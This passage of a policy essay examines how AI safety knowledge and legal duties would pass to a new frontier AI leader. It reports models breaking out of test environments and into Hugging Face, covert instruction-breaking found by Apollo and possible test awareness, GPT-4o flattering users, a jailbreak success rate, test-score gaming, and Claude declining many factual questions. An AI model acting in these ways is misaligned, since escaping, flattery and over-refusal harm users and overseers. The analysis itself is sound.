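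Neither man's departure automatically helps the next leading developer. Safety staff who follow Bengio's advice to leave the frontier companies altogether may do valuable work, but they will advise a new leader only if that company asks them to.

Companies also have legal ways to stop knowledge from leaving. Before May 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Bot Mutiny notes that in 2026 OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Companies need to protect real secrets, but such cases may also discourage people from discussing safety problems with friends at other developers.

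In the model of *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000), employees in effect pay for the chance to learn know-how they can take elsewhere, for instance by accepting lower wages, so their employer still has enough reason to invent. Safety knowledge fits this model poorly because much of its benefit goes to the public. A researcher may therefore not earn much by taking it to a new company, and the employer may produce too little of it.

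### From Anthropic's paper to DeepSeek's model

A published method can cross borders without anyone changing jobs. In December 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a way to train a model to avoid harmful answers with little human labeling:

1. The model answers a harmful request.
2. It criticizes its own answer according to a written principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrites it.
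3. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices train a second model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning.

Two years later, DeepSeek reported that it had used the constitutional approach in training its V3 model. For questions whose answers a computer couldn't check, the model's own votes on the quality of answers guided further training. The method had reached a Chinese competitor through a paper alone. But DeepSeek described it mainly as a way to get better answers to open-ended questions, and the method doesn't require a developer to choose strict safety principles.

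DeepSeek's models remained easy to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. The center has an interest in promoting American AI, and it tested only one older DeepSeek model, but the gap is very large. Learning how to train on written principles evidently didn't give DeepSeek the same safeguards as its rivals.

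Developers can also learn from each other's publications what doesn't work. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, on experiments with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

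The last finding may be the most useful to a competitor. A developer that trained its model on cases like the test would see the score improve and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The paper warns against this. Any developer can write its own advice examples and stories, but it can't assume that the same mixture will work on a different model, and it needs good audits of its own to find out.

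### How OpenAI missed a flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had done well in standard tests and user trials. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

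OpenAI thought its model's flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Other developers could learn from OpenAI's account to test for flattery and to take their testers' unease more seriously.

Other developers couldn't learn exactly how OpenAI had balanced the training signals or what its testers had noticed, so a developer that wanted to avoid the same fault would have to run its own experiments. OpenAI explained the problem because millions of people had seen it. A company that finds a training fault before release has much less reason to publish an account of it.

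In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The timing suggests that both companies had similar weaknesses before either could learn from the other's public account. Sharing near misses early would be more useful than publishing a report after outsiders have been harmed.

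### Do newcomers use what others publish?

xAI used a published test when it wrote its 2025 safety framework. MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures whether a model says things it doesn't believe when under pressure. xAI set itself the target of keeping dishonest answers below one in two. A newcomer can adopt a test in days, but the test doesn't tell it what result should be good enough.

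Chinese developers publish safety tools as well as using them. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that check requests and answers for harmful content in 119 languages. Meta had released a similar tool, Llama Guard, almost two years earlier. Such filters work well when a company runs the model on its own computers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out or train the model to stop refusing.

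Open-weight developers therefore need methods that change the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 further training steps, although it could still use such information if a question supplied it. OpenAI took a similar approach with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Another developer could copy the idea from these publications but would have to build its own filters.

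### Forums and outside testers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could let each company learn about incidents that the others won't publish. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The six didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

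Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful. Each company learned something about its own models without getting the other's test software. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a free testing tool in which one AI model holds conversations with the model under test and another scores the results.

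Independent evaluators spread knowledge more widely because they work with several companies. Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deception by AI, developed tests of whether models secretly break their instructions. It found such behavior in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, then worked with OpenAI on training to reduce it. In their 2025 study, the training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing more often that it was being tested.

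Evaluators also develop the tacit judgment that is hardest to publish. METR's staff have examined internal work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can recognize a mistake at one company that they have already seen at the other. But they have to keep each company's secrets, and a developer can refuse to give them access.

If a Chinese open-weight developer took the lead, evaluators could download its model and test it without needing the company's permission. But they still couldn't see how the company had trained it, and they would find any serious fault only after the model was public.

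## Which rules would bind whoever leads?

A voluntary commitment by one leader doesn't bind the next. A law can bind both by attaching a duty to an activity instead of a company, for example by requiring safety tests from anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The duty would then also apply to companies that don't exist yet. But it would miss a company that reached the frontier with less computing power, so the law's coverage depends on how lawmakers define the activity.

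AI laws usually define a frontier model by the number of operations, meaning single additions and multiplications, that chips perform to train it. A training run of 10^26 operations costs very roughly $100 million. The test is practical because a developer can work out the number before training starts, but the number is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
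|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Anyone training above 10^26 operations, with stricter duties if revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Main stricter duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on risks from internal use | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company |
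| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can also place a model in this category if it falls below the threshold but has comparable capabilities.

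In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send the Commission a report on each model's risks before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers still apply to Meta, which must show in another way that it meets them.

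The EU has started to use its powers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received such requests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is unclear how many models the Commission could examine closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

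California leaves more to the developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of making an important change. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety, and mostly requires a company to keep its own voluntary promises until it changes them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was compatible with the law, and a new leader could publish a much weaker framework from the start.

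Developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days, but the section on fines covers only large developers. Even for them, the fines are small relative to their income. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU could have fined it up to about $135 million this year, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue but less than it recently earned in a day.

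New York's law closely tracks California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer must also file an ownership statement and renew it whenever a frontier model changes owner. A private company must name every owner of 5% or more, but a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, so Anthropic will have to disclose less than OpenAI.

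In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). As of December 2026, California's law remains in force, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

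### Three possible successors

Suppose a new American company raises $10 billion, trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and releases it on 1 March 2027. It earns $2 billion by the end of the year. The EU's strict duties apply as soon as the company offers the model in Europe. California's and New York's basic duties apply at once, but the duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts only on 1 January 2028, because both states base that duty on the previous calendar year's revenue. This ten-month delay is more than three times the median developer lead, so the company could take and lose first place before the framework duty applied.

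Similarly, a $500 million revenue test would have classed Anthropic as a small company throughout both of its leads in 2024, because its annualized revenue was about $100 million at the start of that year.

There is no delay if the newcomer belongs to a rich corporate group, because the law also counts the revenue of companies under common control. A new laboratory owned by Amazon would be a large developer from the day it began training. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that major investors' revenue might also count. That seems doubtful for an investor with a small stake, since the law's definition requires control.

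An independent company that sells nothing could stay below the revenue threshold for years. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, planned to operate this way. The EU's rules mostly concern models on the European market, so they would do little to constrain such a company. If AI comes to do most AI research, the most capable model could belong to a company that uses it only internally. None of these three laws would necessarily require such a company to have a safety framework.

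A small company with an efficient training method is even harder to catch, as DeepSeek has already shown. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American ones. The further training that produced R1 added little to that total. Yet R1 was only five weeks behind the frontier on the ECI when it came out.

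A company like this would have the EU's basic duties when it released its model there. It would have the strict ones only if the Commission judged the model capable enough, and the act sets no deadline for noticing such a model. The company would have no duties under the California or New York law, however capable its model was. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to change them, which would probably take a year or more.

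Better methods will widen this gap unless the thresholds are changed. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a level that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. The leader will presumably have more capable models by then, but a model with dangerous abilities will still be dangerous even if a rival's model is more capable.

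A Chinese open-weight developer that trains above 10^26 operations has legal duties, at least on paper, in both the EU and California. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, even for free, and the exemptions for open models don't cover those above the systemic-risk threshold. In California, making a model available for copying counts as deploying it, and SB 53 has no exception for foreign companies. Alibaba would easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold because the whole group's sales count.

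The difficulty is enforcement. California's attorney general would have to sue, and then collect the money from a company that may have no property in the United States. Alibaba runs a cloud business in America and Europe, so it has much more to lose there than DeepSeek. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. An American cloud company that offers the downloaded model isn't a frontier developer under California's law, because it didn't train the model.

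| Successor | Strict duties in the EU | Strict duties in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Rich American entrant | On release in Europe | Up to a year after it starts earning enough, or never if it sells too little |
| Small company with an efficient method | Only if the Commission designates its model, with no deadline | None without a change in the law |
| Chinese open-weight developer above 10^26 operations | On release in Europe, but downloaded copies remain | Immediately or the next year, depending on revenue, but hard to enforce |

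### The bills in Congress

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with four other members of the House. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer that trains above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
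| One that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, register |
| One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access and get an assessment at least every six months |

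The bill would cover the rich American entrant much sooner than the state laws do. It would require monthly checks of revenue and spending and give a company 90 days to comply after it first qualifies, so once the law was fully in effect, the longest delay would be about four months. A company with no revenue would still fall outside the two higher tiers.

The small company with an efficient method would escape the bill's rules entirely, and regulators couldn't change that because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, so only Congress could respond if such a company took the lead. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that restriction is aimed at the laws in California and New York and a similar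 one in Illinois.

The bill's strongest power, which applies to all three tiers, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could appeal to a judge.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill in September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

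Anthropic has been offering Congress a weaker proposal. Politico published the company's confidential draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

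*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) contains the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's draft bill. Evaluators need a license under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from allowing it.

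The draft also doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That is a serious gap in rules meant to outlast today's leaders. The next leader may have much more dangerous models, and the draft would already have overridden the state laws that could have filled the gap. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

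Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft left out some ideas that Anthropic supports but hasn't yet turned into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticizes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

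There is a serious argument for involving a court, because a government that can halt one company's models can also decide who leads, and a president could use that power against a company he dislikes. But going to court first could take too long when danger is imminent. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because an order can take effect quickly but expires unless the government can justify it.

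### Duties inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's legal structure can also include safety duties. These are harder to change than a safety framework, but they bind only that company.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled the company. Under the commitments OpenAI made to them, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, even though it owned only about a quarter of the shares after the restructuring. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

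Two states can hold OpenAI to these undertakings, which contain no exception for competition. The undertakings are therefore stronger than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the directors ignored profits in a particular decision. The undertakings also bind only OpenAI, so they don't apply if Anthropic or Google has the better model.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trustees can replace directors but can't order the company to hold back a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

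The stock market listing brings in investors who may care more about next quarter's results than about the trust's purpose. But a very large number of small shareholders is also harder to organize into a supermajority. How much that protects the trust depends on how many votes the founders and early investors hold.

The listing has also made one of Anthropic's duties easier to enforce. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. While a company is private, they need to own 2% of its shares, which would be worth $30 billion at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, but once it is listed, $2 million worth is enough. Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win, because courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike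 the balance.

### Who gets the weights after a sale or a bankruptcy?

What happens to these duties depends on what the buyer buys. If it buys the shares, the company continues to exist and keeps its contracts, legal duties and undertakings to the states. OpenAI's directors would have to approve a merger, so a buyer would probably need the foundation's support. Delaware law lets an ordinary majority of shares approve a merger that turns a public benefit corporation into a normal company, unless its charter requires a larger majority. A buyer that won over Anthropic's board and the holders of most of its voting shares could therefore remove the public benefit duty, and possibly the trust.

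A buyer that acquires only a developer's assets, such as its model weights (the trained parameters), chips and data, usually doesn't take on the developer's obligations. The FTC's letter about WhatsApp suggests that promises to customers about their data may still bind the buyer, but a trust attached to Anthropic's shares wouldn't bind the new owner of a copy of Claude.

The state laws have a gap here too. California and New York both define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a company that bought the weights and only ran the model would not qualify. New York might learn about a sale between two large developers from their ownership statements, but it might not learn about a sale to a newcomer.

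Bankruptcy makes a sale of assets more likely. In a reorganization, the existing managers usually stay in charge under court supervision, while in a liquidation a trustee takes over and sells the company's assets. In either case, the court can let a buyer take the assets free of most earlier claims, and it looks mainly at how much money the creditors will get. State officials can still enforce safety laws against a bankrupt company and could object to a sale, but the law doesn't require the judge to choose the most careful bidder.

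If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its most likely successor would be one of its own suppliers. The developer's model weights would legally belong to it, or to a lender that had accepted them as security. But OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights would still be on servers rented from cloud companies, which would probably also be among the biggest creditors. Microsoft has a further advantage, because its agreement with OpenAI lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032.

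The genetic testing company 23andMe is the closest precedent. It went bankrupt in March 2025 while holding the genetic data of about 15 million people. US bankruptcy law has special rules for selling personal data, so the court appointed an independent expert to examine the sale. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder won the bidding, paid $305 million and promised to follow the existing privacy policy.

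No similar rule protects model weights. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but an American buyer with no experience in guarding dangerous models would face no equivalent review. Thieves might also steal the weights before a sale if the security staff left when the company stopped paying them. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks have had to plan in advance for their own failure. Lawmakers could require the same of frontier developers and apply the safety duties to anyone who controls the weights of a frontier model, even if someone else trained it.

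### Do the rules protect today's leaders?

Many critics of AI regulation argue that it helps the companies it is meant to restrain. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and audits over billions of dollars in sales, while a newcomer can't.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 40% for one with $50 million.

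The best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies they shared visitors' data with. In the short run, websites used 15% fewer of these companies, and market concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, rose 17%. Websites were more likely to drop the smaller companies, so Google gained market share.

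There is less evidence about AI. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission, estimated that setting up the quality management system for a high-risk AI product would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. That is a lot for a start-up with ten employees, but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The estimate also concerns a different part of the AI Act.

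Supporters reply that the thresholds spare small firms. The GDPR applied to almost every business, whereas the American rules exempt nearly all AI companies from their costly duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer at the bottom of the bill's second tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would add about 6% to that spending. Obtaining chips and capital is a much bigger obstacle for a newcomer.

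The leading companies also disagree about regulation, which suggests that it doesn't clearly benefit them all. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Meta set up a political fund in California to support candidates who favor lighter rules. Anthropic's support could still be partly self-interested, since the company already had a framework and the law would force its competitors to write one.

The reply is convincing about costs, but any exemption that protects newcomers makes the succession problem worse by delaying the rules for a newcomer that takes the lead. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

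Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by asking every developer above a low threshold for a few cheap tests of dangerous abilities, and imposing the expensive duties only on those whose models have them. A small company with a harmless model would pay little, but one with a dangerous model would face the expensive duties even if it had trained the model efficiently or hadn't sold much yet. The EU's power to designate models by capability comes closest to this, but it depends on officials identifying dangerous models in time.
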